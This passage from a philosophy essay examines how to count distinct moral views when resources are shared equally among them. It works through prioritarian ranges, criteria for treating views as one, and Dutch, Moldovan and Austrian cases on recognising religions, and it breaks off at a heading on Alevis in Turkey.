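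Aboodi thinks the method can work for people who build the hypotheses themselves. His example is Inti, who isn't sure whether animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns. She rates avoiding the fish at −1 either way. She rates eating it at 1 if animal suffering is negligible and at −6, in the same unit, if it isn't. With 50% credence in each hypothesis, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she avoids it. Groups that are dividing resources are usually more like the person torn between Ross and Singer, because their views come from different people and have no common unit. Under Carr's approach, the equal-share rule would also have no distinct views to divide resources among.

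A very strict definition of a theory would settle the count in principle. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defines a moral theory as a "maximally consistent conjunction of propositions about moral facts". Such a theory answers every moral question, so two people hold the same theory only if they agree on all of them. The definition causes no problem in that paper, which divides resources by credence. But the number of possible theories grows very quickly with the number of questions. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions allow 2^20, or about a million, complete theories.

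Giving each complete theory an equal share would reward outlooks that leave questions open. Suppose one religion answers 18 of the 20 questions and another outlook answers only ten. The religion is compatible with 2^2 = 4 complete theories and the other outlook with 2^10 = 1,024. If only these theories received shares, the religion would get 0.4% of the resources and the other outlook 99.6%. A group could increase its total share by dropping some of its doctrines.

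### Giving Tracy's theories equal shares

The fine-grained principle has the opposite effect on a view when it is used to divide resources. Suppose Tracy's theories are the recognised views in a society with 100 units to divide. Under the principle there are 99 views, so each receives about 1.01 units, and the 98 prioritarian views together receive about 99. The table compares what utilitarianism receives under three rules. Under My Favourite Theory, everything goes to the theory with the most credence.

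| Rule | Utilitarianism's units if prioritarianism is one theory | Utilitarianism's units if it is 98 theories |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 0 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 1 |
| Shares by credence | 2 | 2 |

Under My Favourite Theory, prioritarianism gets everything if it counts as one theory and nothing if it is split into versions. Under equal shares, splitting it raises its share from half to nearly everything. The equal-share result in the last column is close to the result by credence only because each version has 1% of Tracy's credence. If she had 50% credence in utilitarianism and spread the rest over the 98 versions, equal shares would still give the prioritarian versions 99 units.

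Giving each distinct view an equal share also reverses the incentives. A prioritarian trying to persuade someone who follows My Favourite Theory should stress how much all prioritarians have in common, but if she is claiming a share for each version of prioritarianism, she should stress that the versions use different exponents.

The principle also depends on what one person is certain of, but people in a society are certain of different things. If two theories count separately whenever anyone thinks they might someday disagree, one doubter can split any view, much as one insincere ranking can break up a set of clones. If they count separately only when everyone thinks so, one person who is certain they will never disagree can merge them. One official could decide for everybody, but the list of views would then depend on which disagreements that official thinks are possible.

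The number of views would probably also grow with the amount to be divided. Moorhouse and MacAskill's classical utilitarians disagree about which physical structures produce the most pleasure. That disagreement may never affect a donor's choice between malaria charities, but it would affect how to use a galaxy. These utilitarians could therefore count as hundreds of views when dividing the stars, even if they count as one when dividing a foundation's budget.

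## Criteria for treating two views as one

The fine-grained principle compares what moral theories prescribe, and giving the same verdicts is one possible criterion for counting two views as one. Four other possible criteria are that the views rest on the same reasons, call for the same use of a share, come from a common tradition, or have adherents who say they hold one view.

Three pairs of views show how the criteria differ. The first is two of the denominations in the running example, which share a scripture but disagree about how God wants people to use resources. The second is a utilitarian and a near-utilitarian who gives very slightly more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The third is a church that reads its scripture as a command to maximise pleasure and a secular society that reaches the same conclusion from a theory of human desires.

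| Criterion | Two denominations | Utilitarian and near-utilitarian | Pleasure-maximising church and secular society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Two views | Two, or one if small differences don't matter | One view |
| Same reasons | One if the reason is the scripture, two if it is their reading of it | Two views | Two views |
| Same use of a share | Two views | Depends on the size of the share | One view |
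| Common tradition | One or two, depending on how far back one looks | One view | Two views |
| Self-identification | Whatever their members say | Whatever they say | Whatever their members say |

### Same verdicts

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows how to state this criterion exactly. It describes a theory's verdicts with a "rightness function", R, which gives the set of permitted options, R(K), for any choice situation K. One example, from the economist Amartya Sen, is the rule that a polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. If a host offers a large, a medium and a small piece, R(K) contains the medium and the small. If the large piece has gone, R(K) contains only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. Two theories give the same verdicts if they have the same rightness function.

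In this exact form, the criterion is transitive, so if A is the same view as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. It also requires no judgement about which differences matter. But a single disagreement about an imaginary case makes two views distinct, so the Northern Utilitarians could count as holding a separate view by adopting their own ruling on a dilemma nobody expects to face.

Views can also split by accident, as Sophie's utilitarianism did. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which studies AI agents that let several moral theories vote on what to do, gives a similar example and warns that analysing an unusual case could always reveal that what seemed to be one theory was really two.

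One could count two views as one if they agree on at least 95 of 100 test cases. The criterion is then no longer transitive, because small disagreements add up, as they did between Tracy's versions of prioritarianism. The result also depends on who chooses the cases. If 30 of them concern worship, the two denominations will probably count separately, but if none do, they may agree on every case. A denomination that wanted its own share would therefore lobby for more questions about worship.

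### The range between utilitarianism and prioritarianism

Cut-offs cause the most trouble where views form an unbroken range. The previous section described each version of prioritarianism by an exponent. Let e be one minus that exponent, so that a person's wellbeing w contributes w^(1 − e) to the value of an outcome. At e = 0 this is utilitarianism, and the view favours the worse off more strongly as e rises.

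When e = 0, giving two people 50 each is as good as giving one 90 and the other 10. The equal amount that is as good falls to 49.8 each at e = 0.01 and approaches 30 each as e approaches 1. Raising e by 0.01 lowers the amount by only about 0.2, which hardly looks like a different moral outlook, but a hundred such steps lower it from 50 to 30.

If views 0.01 apart always count as one, and sameness is transitive, then the whole range is one view. Otherwise there must be a cut somewhere. A cut at 0.3 would separate the views at 0.299 and 0.301, which are almost indistinguishable, while grouping the view at 0.301 with the one at 0.9. Nothing about the views explains why the cut should be at 0.3 rather than 0.31.

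If the range of e is not divided, it contains infinitely many views, because there is always another value between any two. These views cannot all receive the same positive share. Dividing the range into bands gives a finite number of views, but that number depends on the width of the bands. The table assumes that the only other views are the religious tradition and the environmental ethic.

| Width of each band | Views from e = 0 to e = 1 | Units for the whole range | Units for each of the other two views |
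|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 83.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 98 | 1 |

Even the choice of scale affects the number of views. A standard extension of the formula lets e rise above 1 without limit. The equal amount is 18 at e = 2 and approaches 10, the level of the worse-off person, as e grows. Dividing this longer range into bands of width 1 in e gives infinitely many views, while dividing it into bands of 5 in the equal amount, from 50 down to 10, gives eight.

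The most defensible place for a cut is at zero, because utilitarianism is the only view in the range that gives no priority to the worse off. But this would group a near-utilitarian at e = 0.01, whose equal amount is 49.8, with someone at e = 2, whose equal amount is 18, rather than with the utilitarian, whose equal amount is 50.

### Same reasons

Treating prioritarianism as a separate view from utilitarianism whenever e is above zero makes sense only if a view's reasons matter more than its verdicts, since a prioritarian with a very small e may seldom choose differently from a utilitarian.

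Dietrich and List describe a theory's reasons in two parts: which properties of the options matter in each situation, and how sets of those properties weigh against one another. Two theories can therefore agree on every verdict and still have different reasons. Suppose one guest avoids the biggest piece of cake because being the biggest on offer always counts against a piece. Another thinks that being large counts against a piece when there are three, and being medium-sized counts against it when there are two. They make exactly the same choices in Sen's example. Dietrich and List prove that any theory in their framework in which different properties matter in different situations, like the second guest's, gives the same verdicts as some theory in which the same properties always matter.

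Philosophers disagree about whether moral views that give the same verdicts for different reasons are one theory or two. Dietrich and List quote Douglas Portmore, who thinks they can be distinct because moral theories are about what *makes* acts right. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely agree in what they recommend, and compared them to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. James Dreier thinks that when theories give the same verdicts, it matters little which we choose. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree with him.

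Philosophers of physics have a similar problem in deciding when two theories make the same claims about the world. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) argues that logical equivalence is too strict a test in some cases, because theories can make the same claims in different vocabularies, and too weak in others. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) examines a looser formal test, under which theories that refer to different sorts of object can still be equivalent. Both problems with logical equivalence would probably arise for moral views. The pleasure-maximising church and the secular society might express the same idea of goodness in different words, while two denominations could recite the same creed and mean different things by it.

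The number of reasons also depends on how one describes them. Someone who values pleasure and beauty appears to have two values, while someone who values only "flourishing", defined as pleasure plus beauty, appears to have one, even though they agree about everything. Dietrich and List show that if one could define properties freely, one could rewrite every theory in their framework to have a single value. They think the results would often be unilluminating, and suggest using only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. If the list of properties is fixed, sameness of reasons is transitive, but people with different moral views may disagree about which properties are natural.

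This criterion is also easy to exploit, since a group can change its justification with little effort. The Northern Utilitarians could start to derive their doctrine from a social contract and the Southern Utilitarians from universal benevolence, without either group changing how it would spend a share. Many adherents have also never worked out why they believe what they do, so they might invent reasons if an official asked for them.

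### Same use of a share

Shares are meant to be spent, so it seems reasonable to ask how each view would spend one. Two views would count as one if the same use were best according to both. This explains why the Northern and Southern Utilitarians should have one share between them, since either group would be content for the other to spend the money. It also explains why two denominations with incompatible aims should have a share each.

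Whether the utilitarian and the near-utilitarian make the same choice depends on the size of their shares. With a small budget, both might buy malaria nets. But suppose each has a galaxy that could support either a billion large minds with a wellbeing of 1,050 each or a trillion small minds with a wellbeing of 1 each. The utilitarian gets totals of 1,050 billion and 1,000 billion, and chooses the large minds. For the near-utilitarian, at e = 0.01, each large mind contributes only 1,050^0.99, or about 979, so her totals are about 979 billion and 1,000 billion, and she chooses the small minds.

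The utilitarian and the near-utilitarian want completely different galaxies, but neither has much reason to object to the other's. The utilitarian thinks the small minds are 95% as good as the large ones, and the near-utilitarian thinks the large minds are 98% as good as the small ones. A more sensible test would be how much value one view would lose if the other spent its share, but that is a matter of degree, so it again requires a cut-off.

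The loss can also differ between the two sides. Suppose an ecumenical church values every kind of Christian worship equally, while two strict denominations each value only their own. The ecumenical church would be happy for either denomination to spend the church's share. Neither denomination would be happy for the other to spend its share, or for the ecumenical church to divide that share among all kinds of worship. Grouping the ecumenical church with both denominations would also group the denominations with each other, though each thinks the other's worship is worthless.

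To claim an extra share, a group only has to say it wants something slightly different, such as the same project in another city. An official could test its sincerity by offering to give the Southern Utilitarians 21 units if the Northern Utilitarians give up their 20. If the two groups had the same aims, the Northern Utilitarians would accept, because more money would go to what they value. But they would refuse if they knew they would lose their place on the list by accepting.

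The criterion also has to ignore deals between people with different views. Suppose people who value bliss and people who value wisdom agree to fund the hybrid society from the Forethought essay on convergence. Each side may regard the other's ideal society as mostly worthless, yet they now want to use their resources in the same way. If they therefore counted as one view, they would lose a share by cooperating.

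### Agreement that may not last

A list of views based on today's verdicts and preferences might soon be out of date. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that some of today's agreement depends on limited technology. For example, people who think wellbeing is pleasure and people who think it is getting what one wants both value good health. With enough technology, each group could design lives to fit its own theory. A life designed for pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other group might consider worse than an ordinary life.

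Two groups' moral views can be like two lists of priorities that begin with the same items, such as curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. After the shared items, the next step towards one group's ideal future closes off the other's.

Agreeing on a theory of wellbeing would not end the disagreement. Two hedonists, like the two classical utilitarians described earlier, can still disagree about which experiences are best, and they may have to compare experiences that no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there is no objective moral truth, shared human preferences are much too weak to lead them to the same answer. When the hedonists reflect, one might trust her first intuitions and the other might prefer simple theories. Some people may also alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training, which would give their views even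 more room to diverge.

The count therefore depends on when an official makes it. If she counts the two hedonists today, they hold one view, whether she compares their verdicts or how they would use a share. After long reflection they may hold two, and a large group of hedonists may hold thousands. If she recounts periodically, people have a financial interest in reaching different conclusions. If she counts once and lets each view's successors divide its share, nobody gains by splitting later, but groups that have already split keep their advantage. The three denominations would permanently have 60 units together, while the utilitarians would have to divide 20 among the factions they form later.

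An official could try to predict what each group would believe after reflection and count those views instead. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some people may want to reflect only in ways that can't lead them away from their starting beliefs, such as a religion or environmentalism. The official would have to decide whether to respect that, which is itself a moral question. Today's count could also be too high, because reflection might lead people to agree if there is a true moral theory to find.

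### Common tradition

Political theorists have had the same difficulty with cultures. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, argues that shared beliefs can't define a culture, because members of every group disagree with each other and share beliefs with outsiders. Requiring people to hold most of the beliefs on a list doesn't help much, because a high threshold excludes some members and a low one admits some outsiders. Phillips, in *What Makes Culture Special?*, also describes Patten's account as a response to this variety within groups.

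Patten instead proposes that people share a culture to the extent that the same formative conditions shaped them and different conditions shaped everyone else. These conditions include schools, families, media, language and political institutions. Many biologists similarly define species by lines of descent instead of shared traits.

Patten's account could be adapted to moral views by counting two views as one if the same institutions taught them to their adherents. A view could then survive great changes in its content. Patten's example of such continuity is Quebec, where values changed dramatically in the 1950s and 1960s but one generation of French-speaking Quebecers still brought up the next. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the moral example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against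 it. The Mormons kept the same view that year if a view is defined by its tradition, but not if it is defined by its verdicts.

Traditions also branch. Patten notes that the French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600. The two were clearly different cultures, so they can't both have been identical to the earlier one. He therefore distinguishes continuing a culture from being the same culture. Two denominations that came from one church are in the same position. If a common ancestor is enough to make them one view, Judaism, Christianity and Islam may be one view too, and it is not obvious how many centuries to go back. If what matters is who teaches people now, the denominations are separate to the degree that they run their own schools and train their own clergy.

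Patten considers the objection that his account produces too many cultures, since every county and family has its own influence on people. He replies that local institutions often pass on the wider culture, and that an influence has to be strong enough to matter for the reasons people care about culture. *Maîtres Chez Nous* (2013), a response to Patten, argues that he still relies on the idea that cultures have a fixed essence, and that his account of continuity can't support the claims that minority communities now make.

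Tradition is the hardest of the five criteria to fake. The Northern Utilitarians can't invent a century of separate teaching, although they could found their own schools and claim a share a generation later. But the criterion depends little on what people believe. The church and the secular society would get two shares and use them identically, while a utilitarian and a near-utilitarian who studied under the same teachers would have to split one. Someone with a completely new moral outlook would have no tradition and perhaps no share.

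### Self-identification

Patten separates culture from identity. Identity is subjective in that people think of themselves as members of a group and value that membership, and objective in that other people classify them. Identity and culture often go together, but not always. Patten cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suggests that Americans increasingly identify with groups that barely exist as separate cultures.

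If adherents decide whether they hold one view, no official has to interpret their doctrines. But this does not prevent a view from splitting in name only, since the Northern and Southern Utilitarians need only say that they are different. Adherents may also disagree about who belongs together, as when a small denomination considers itself part of a larger tradition but the other denominations consider it heretical.

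One way to settle such disputes is to have everyone choose a single label from a list. This sorts people into separate groups, and sharing a label is transitive. But whoever writes the list decides how many groups there can be. The near-utilitarian will probably choose "utilitarian" if the list has no closer label. If people wrote their own labels instead, the 1,000 people in the example could claim up to 1,000 views.

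### How the reason for equal shares affects the unit

*Individuating Cultures* notes that when researchers decide which differences between populations matter, they also determine which units they will find. For example, anthropologists who distinguish Hawaiian from Omaha kinship systems are treating a culture as a regulated system of social exchange. Patten likewise accepts that identifying cultures has a "pragmatic aspect", because it depends partly on which questions people want to answer. So perhaps the purpose of equal shares determines what should count as one view, but each of the four reasons for giving views equal standing favours a different unit.

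Fairness to adherents supports the headcount rule, because people are the ones who lose when nobody funds what they care about. A supporter of equal shares could reply that a society is unfair to someone if it spends nothing on her values, however few people share them. That would support the same-use criterion, since she loses nothing if other people with the same aims spend the money. But it would justify only some minimum for each view, not an equal share.

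According to the principle of indifference, as *How to be indifferent* explains it, someone whose evidence supports no possibility over any other should give them all the same credence. A person with no evidence about which of the three views in the running example is true would therefore give each a credence of 1/3. If she lists the three denominations separately, she has five possibilities and gives each 1/5, so her credence in the religious tradition as a whole rises from 1/3 to 3/5 even though her evidence hasn't changed. This is the counting problem again, with probabilities in place of units, so her ignorance gives her no way to decide how many views there are.

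She could try to use the finest possible list. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of university course notes, objects that often there is no finest list, or there are several that give contradictory results. The range of prioritarian views has no finest list, because one can always divide it further. She could instead start with the most basic question. If that is whether morality comes from God, the religious tradition gets 1/2 and the other two views get 1/4 each. But a utilitarian might say the most basic question is whether anything except pleasure matters, in which case utilitarianism gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

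*How to be indifferent* defends the principle against this problem and offers two guides for dealing with it. But even a successful defence would justify equal shares only to people who think the evidence is evenly balanced, and most committed utilitarians and religious believers think it favours their own view.

Valuing variety is a reason to measure *how* different views are. A society of utilitarians gains almost no variety from a near-utilitarian, but a good deal from its first environmentalist. Valuing variety doesn't require a whole number of views, and it fits better with letting similar views share a portion than with any of the five criteria.

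If the aim is peace, there is a case for counting organised groups, because a settlement needs parties that can cause trouble and can also keep a promise. Political scientists call democracies "consociational" when they share power between the main groups in a divided society. In the model that Stojanovic (2018) describes, "all significant segments" of the society take part in the executive and have some autonomy, with proportional representation and minority vetoes on vital issues. Juon (2020) reports considerable evidence that sharing power helps to pacify divided places, but less is known about the best way to organise it. Corporate power-sharing gives government quotas and vetoes to specific ethnic groups, so somebody has to decide which groups to name. Other arrangements let groups form themselves, for instance by competing in elections.

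On this approach, denominations with bishops, buildings and members who follow instructions would each count as a party. Five hundred unorganised utilitarians might not count, nor might 100 environmentalists who threaten nobody. Groups would therefore gain by organising, and perhaps by seeming dangerous. This would be a strange result for anyone who also supports equal shares because they want to be fair to small views.

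### Whether a principled criterion exists

The best argument for a principled criterion starts from easy cases. Hardly anyone would give two shares to the Northern and Southern Utilitarians, or a single share to the utilitarians and the environmentalists. Gustafsson's reply to the case of Tracy similarly relied on the idea that people who are sure certain theories belong together must have some non-arbitrary way of grouping them. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed the fine-grained principle, Patten proposed common formation for cultures, and Dietrich and List proposed a way to distinguish theories by their reasons.

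These writers were not trying to divide resources between moral views, but an advocate of equal shares could build a criterion for that purpose. Because shares exist to be used, two views should count as one if and only if they would always recommend the same use of a share. This exact version is transitive, does not depend on what the views are called, and follows from the purpose of shares. Its weakness is that, across the range of prioritarian views, tiny differences in values can lead to different uses of a galaxy, so the criterion counts infinitely many views.

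The advocate could answer that unclear boundaries don't make a distinction useless, since biologists count species even though some populations are hard to classify. But a biologist can leave a doubtful population unclassified, while the equal-share rule needs an exact count before anyone receives anything. With 100 units to divide, five clear views and one doubtful case, each view gets 20 units if the doubtful case is treated as a version of another view and 16.7 if it counts separately.

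This would not trouble someone who thinks that counting views is a matter of convention. Patten's "pragmatic aspect" goes some way towards this position, and a defender could support it by comparing it to the voting age. That rule is public, applies to everyone, and is hard for any individual to manipulate, even though people do not acquire good judgement on their eighteenth birthday. Similarly, a society could agree on a procedure for counting views before anyone knew whom it would favour.

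The comparison with the voting age is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone reaches 18, so an arbitrary voting age delays each person's vote by a few years at most, while a view on the wrong side of a line could lose its share permanently. It would also be hard to find designers who didn't know whom the procedure would favour, because anyone able to design it would already have moral views.

Scepticism has the most support among people who write about cultures. Patten names Appiah, Seyla Benhabib, Samuel Scheffler and Brian Barry among the critics who have attacked the idea of culture behind multiculturalism. Sceptics argue that if cultures are uniform and sharply bounded, hardly any exist, and protecting them could oppress members who disagree with the official version. If cultures are varied and overlapping, they say, nobody can tell how many there are or what each should get. Benhabib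 says she doesn't believe cultures can be identified as "meaningfully discrete wholes".

The equal-share rule seems to assume that moral views are fairly coherent and distinct, and that each person holds one. Levine quotes thinkers from the radical left to the radical right who make similar assumptions about cultures, and who think people belong to a culture much as citizens belong to a country. He includes John Rawls's account of a moral or religious doctrine as something that organises values in a "more or less consistent and coherent manner". Many people's values are less orderly. Someone might go to church, give money according to utilitarian arguments, and think that wild places matter in themselves. The 1,000 people in the running example each hold a single view only because the arithmetic requires it.

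A sceptic about moral views could add the prioritarian range to this dilemma and conclude that societies should use only rules that don't require a count. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* makes a choice of this kind. One way of giving votes to theories was very sensitive to splitting, so the paper uses another, under which splitting a theory changes nothing as long as its versions have the same preferences.

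The sceptics are right that there is no correct number of views, at least where views form a continuous range. But some counts are still better than others. For example, a list that gives separate shares to the Northern and Southern Utilitarians is worse than one that doesn't. The same-use criterion gives the best explanation of why. If officials could find out what people really wanted, it could also rule out many splits that exist in name only. Somebody would still have to settle difficult cases by convention, as governments and courts already have to do for religions.

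## How states and courts decide which religions count separately

When a state gives something to each recognised religion, its officials have to decide what counts as one religion. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of religion. The case summary *Metropolitan Church Of Bessarabia And Others v Moldova* quotes a 2001 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that this freedom rules out "any appreciation by the state of the legitimacy of religious beliefs". European officials may therefore have to tell two religions apart without judging the merits of either.

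Alevis, a religious minority mostly of Turkish origin who worship in cemevis instead of mosques, are hard to classify. According to Law & Religion UK's *Alevis and religious discrimination* (2016), it is an open question for the Sunni Muslim majority whether Alevism is a separate religion or a heretical branch of Islam. Alevis disagree among themselves too, and the question has come up in at least three countries.

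### Dutch broadcasting time

The Netherlands came closest to the equal-share rule when it divided time on public radio and television. The minister responsible for the media told parliament in *Vaststelling van een nieuwe Mediawet* (2009) that churches and other worldview organisations had received airtime since 1957. The regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, recognised seven "main currents" in its *Beleidsregels aanwijzing kerkgenootschappen en genootschappen op geestelijke grondslag 2010−2015* (2010) and gave airtime to only one organisation for each.

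The regulator divided a quarter of the hours equally among the seven currents, so that viewers could find and recognise even the smallest current's programmes. It divided the other three quarters by size. A current with at least two million people received 20 parts, one with between 500,000 and two million received 13, and a smaller one received 3. The table shows the hours for 2005 to 2010, when the same formula applied.

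| Main current | Size class | Television hours | Radio hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestantism | Large | 104 | 286 |
| Catholicism | Large | 94 | 286 |
| Islam | Middle | 65 | 195 |
| Humanism | Small | 32 | 130 |
| Hinduism | Small | 25 | 91 |
| Buddhism | Small | 25 | 78 |
| Judaism | Small | 25 | 78 |

The formula alone would give each large current 26.7% of the hours, Islam 18.6% and each small current 7%. For television, that is about 99, 69 and 26 hours, close to what they received.

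This is the fixed pot described earlier, but with three size classes instead of an exact headcount, and each tradition's total depends heavily on which currents the list counts separately. If Catholics and Protestants had counted as one current instead of two, their share of the hours would have fallen from 53.3% to 37.5%, and Islam's would have risen from 18.6% to 25.8%. Counting a small group separately could raise a large group's total, while an even split could lower it. If Alevis had counted as a small current and the other Muslims had stayed in the middle class, the two Muslim currents would have had 23.9% between them. But if Muslims had split into two groups of fewer than 500,000 each, both would have fallen into the smallest class, and their total would have dropped to 14%.

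The regulator defined a main current as one that helps make up the country's plural religious culture through its number of followers, its history there, or both. A court in Amsterdam had accepted in 1999 that a current could have historical rights that a newer one of the same size lacked. The minister, Ronald Plasterk, assured parliament that the regulator did not interfere with any group's doctrine or organisation and dealt only with the consequences of its request for airtime. That may be true of individual applications, but someone still decided to count Catholics and Protestants as two currents and Sunnis, Shiites and Alevis as one, and the reason had more to do with Dutch history than with how much the groups disagreed.

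### One organisation per current

The regulator allowed one organisation per current because it had been trying since 1988 to stop airtime from fragmenting. Fifteen Protestant churches complied by setting up a joint foundation. According to a clarification by the Commissariaat voor de Media (2007), two Hindu organisations, one claiming to represent 80% of Dutch Hindus and the other 20%, applied at the same time and refused to cooperate. The regulator repeatedly rejected both, so there was no Hindu airtime for years, until the two agreed to work together and received it in 1993.

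In 2005 the regulator made an exception for Muslims and told two rival bodies to share the airtime. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that it did so because neither body alone represented the diversity of the Muslim community. In January 2007 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled against giving the airtime to two Muslim organisations instead of one. The regulator then warned both that they could lose the airtime. By October they had formed a single foundation, on the Protestant model, which divided the hours between two broadcasters that made their own programmes.

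The merger seems to have gone badly for the smaller groups. According to the blog Islam in Europe (2007), which relayed a Dutch television report, representatives of the Alevis and the Ahmadiyya, another Muslim minority, had mostly run one of the two broadcasters. After the forced merger, these representatives said that orthodox directors had pushed them out. This is thin evidence for what happened on the board. The claim that quarrels within the foundation led both broadcasters to announce that they would close comes from a 2009 post on the same blog.

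Another applicant tried to replace them, saying that it united Alevis, Shiites, Sunnis and Ahmadis, but the regulator distrusted its management and feared a repeat of the old conflicts, according to a 2010 post on the blog Islam in Europe. The government later confirmed to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this applicant had not received the airtime. The regulator eventually brought several Muslim currents together in a new broadcaster, licensed until the end of 2015. Boeddhistisch Dagblad, a Dutch Buddhist newspaper, noted that the new public broadcasting system would have no place for small worldview broadcasters after that.

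The regulator also changed how it chose between rivals within one current. Under its 2004 policy, if religious differences made cooperation impossible, the airtime would normally go to whichever applicant represented the most sub-currents and was open to others joining, so an alliance of small groups could beat a rival with more followers. Under the rules for 2010 to 2015, the airtime could go to the applicant with the most followers, which gave a large group less reason to compromise. The regulator kept the right to depart from these rules if, for example, one side deliberately refused to cooperate.

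### A church that left another church

A dispute in Moldova concerned whether an existing church could prevent the state from recognising a new one. The Metropolitan Church of Bessarabia, an Orthodox church, split from the Metropolitan Church of Moldova in 1992. According to the Council of Europe's *Metropolitan Church of Bessarabia v. Republic of Moldova* (2001), the authorities refused to recognise it, and the Supreme Court of Justice agreed that only the Metropolitan Church of Moldova could decide whether to do so. Without recognition, the new church had no legal protection, its priests could not hold services, and its members could not meet to worship.

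In December 2001 the Strasbourg court ruled against Moldova. The government argued that it had tolerated the church, but the judges held that this was no substitute for recognizing it. They also held that when religious groups are in conflict, the state should not remove the tension by eliminating pluralism. Law and Pluralism summarizes the state's job as making sure that the competing groups tolerate each other.

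This rules out the simplest test a state could use, which is to ask the existing body. A church that has just lost members has every reason to say that they still belong to it. The ruling did not lead to quick registration for everyone. Moldova amended its law on religious denominations in July 2002, but the True Orthodox Church, another Orthodox group, received no reply to its registration request of June 2004, according to the judgment in *Biserica Adevarat Ortodoxa din Moldova v. Moldova*. The Strasbourg court found a violation there too, and Cranmer notes that this was not Moldova's first defeat over registration. The governments that supervise the Court's judgments passed an interim resolution on the Bessarabian case as late as March 2006.

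### Alevis and Islam in Austria

Austria has two levels of official status for religions. A "registered religious community" has legal personality, so it can act in law as an organisation. It needs at least 300 members living in Austria who belong to no other registered or recognised religion, and its statutes must set out a doctrine that differs from those of existing communities. A "recognised religious society" has a higher status and needs members equal to at least 0.2% of the population, which was about 16,000 people in 2010. The law also required it to have existed for 20 years, including ten as a registered community.

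Austria recognised Islam in 1912, but only as taught by the Hanafi school. According to an official answer published by the Austrian Parliament, the Constitutional Court removed that restriction in 1987, so that recognition covered all of Islam. A single body, the Islamic Religious Community in Austria, represented Muslims.

In March 2009 an Alevi association in Vienna applied for recognition as the "Islamic Alevi" community, or at least for registration. It said it spoke for 60,000 Alevis, who were Muslims but held different beliefs from the existing Islamic Religious Community. It said they did not follow the five pillars, they read the Quran as a book of faith rather than law, and men and women prayed together. The Islamic Religious Community objected that Alevis were not Muslims and asked for every reference to Islam to be removed from the application.

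The minister rejected the application on the opposite ground, reasoning that the applicants were legally Muslims because they called themselves Muslims, and that Islam already had a recognised body. The Islamic Religious Community approved of the decision but said the reasoning was wrong. Alevis therefore could not form their own community, because the minister considered them Muslims, or join the existing one, because its leaders did not. The applicants pointed out that Christians, by contrast, could move from one church to another and remain Christians in law.

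Austria's Constitutional Court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2010), overturned the refusal to register the Alevis. It found that the law did not limit Islam to one community, and said that such a limit would conflict with Article 9. It held that a neutral state may not decree a unity that the believers themselves deny, that does not exist in fact and that theology does not sufficiently support. Officials should have examined whether the Alevis' statutes described a different doctrine, without deciding whether that doctrine was legitimate.

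This ruling relies on a group's self-definition, but not on that alone, because it also includes the clause about theology. A group that denied any connection with a religion whose doctrine it shared word for word might still lose. The court also left the final decision to the minister. According to its press release, the minister had to examine the application again but could not refuse it on the ground that an Islamic body already existed.

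### The second Alevi community

The minister registered the Vienna association's community on 16 December 2010, and it later became a recognised religious society. On the same day she refused to register another Alevi body, and the dispute that followed lasted more than thirteen years. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Föderation der Aleviten Gemeinden in Österreich v. Austria* (2024) sets out the history of the dispute.

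The applicant was a federation of Alevi associations with more than 6,000 members. The Vienna association had belonged to the federation, which said the association had applied without its knowledge. The Vienna association called Alevism Islamic, whereas the federation described it as an independent faith with particular links to Islam. The federation's first draft statutes had called Alevism an "independent entity within Islam", but later versions dropped the phrase. The federation said it had used the early wording to try to reach a compromise with the Vienna association, and changed it when that failed.

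The minister found the two sets of statutes almost identical and concluded that the supposed differences did not exist. In 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court set this decision aside, ruling that she should have looked only at the statutes and not at how the federation's representatives had behaved. The next year the ministry refused again, based only on the statutes.

The federation kept trying to look different from its rival, renaming its proposed community "Alevi-Bektashi" and then "European-Alevi". In January 2019, at a hearing in Vienna, it received a complete copy of its rival's statutes for the first time, and within three weeks it had submitted a new version of its own with a table listing the differences. The Vienna Administrative Court held the changes against it. The judge thought that the federation had changed its statutes only to set itself apart, that nobody could now tell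 what its doctrine was, and that it treated the statutes as a means of getting registered. The judge also noted that the federation defined a member as anyone living in Austria who professed Alevism, which would include members of the rival community. About 600 of its followers had come to one of the hearings to confirm that they belonged to it, but the judge did not hear them.

This closely resembles the problem of the Northern and Southern Utilitarians. A rule that requires a difference in doctrine gives groups a reason to produce one, and an official who sees this has a reason to disbelieve them. But the federation's history fits a sincere disagreement at least as well as a fake one. It fell out with the Vienna association before either had legal status as a religious community, and a group that has just split from another will naturally have similar documents.

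In March 2024 the Strasbourg court found that Austria had violated Article 9 because its authorities had not given relevant and sufficient reasons for the refusal. The court did not find that the federation was a separate religion. Lesseliers (2024), in *Föderation der Aleviten Gemeinden in Österreich v. Austria*, sees the judgment as part of a trend towards stronger protection for religious associations.

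One judge, Faris Vehabović, dissented, arguing that Article 9 gives nobody a right to a particular legal status and that registering a second community with nearly the same doctrine adds nothing to religious freedom. His argument is reasonable if freedom means being able to practise one's religion, since the federation already had legal personality as an ordinary association and could operate. It is less convincing if freedom includes choosing who speaks for you, which is what the two Alevi groups were fighting about.

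### Public services for Alevis in Turkey

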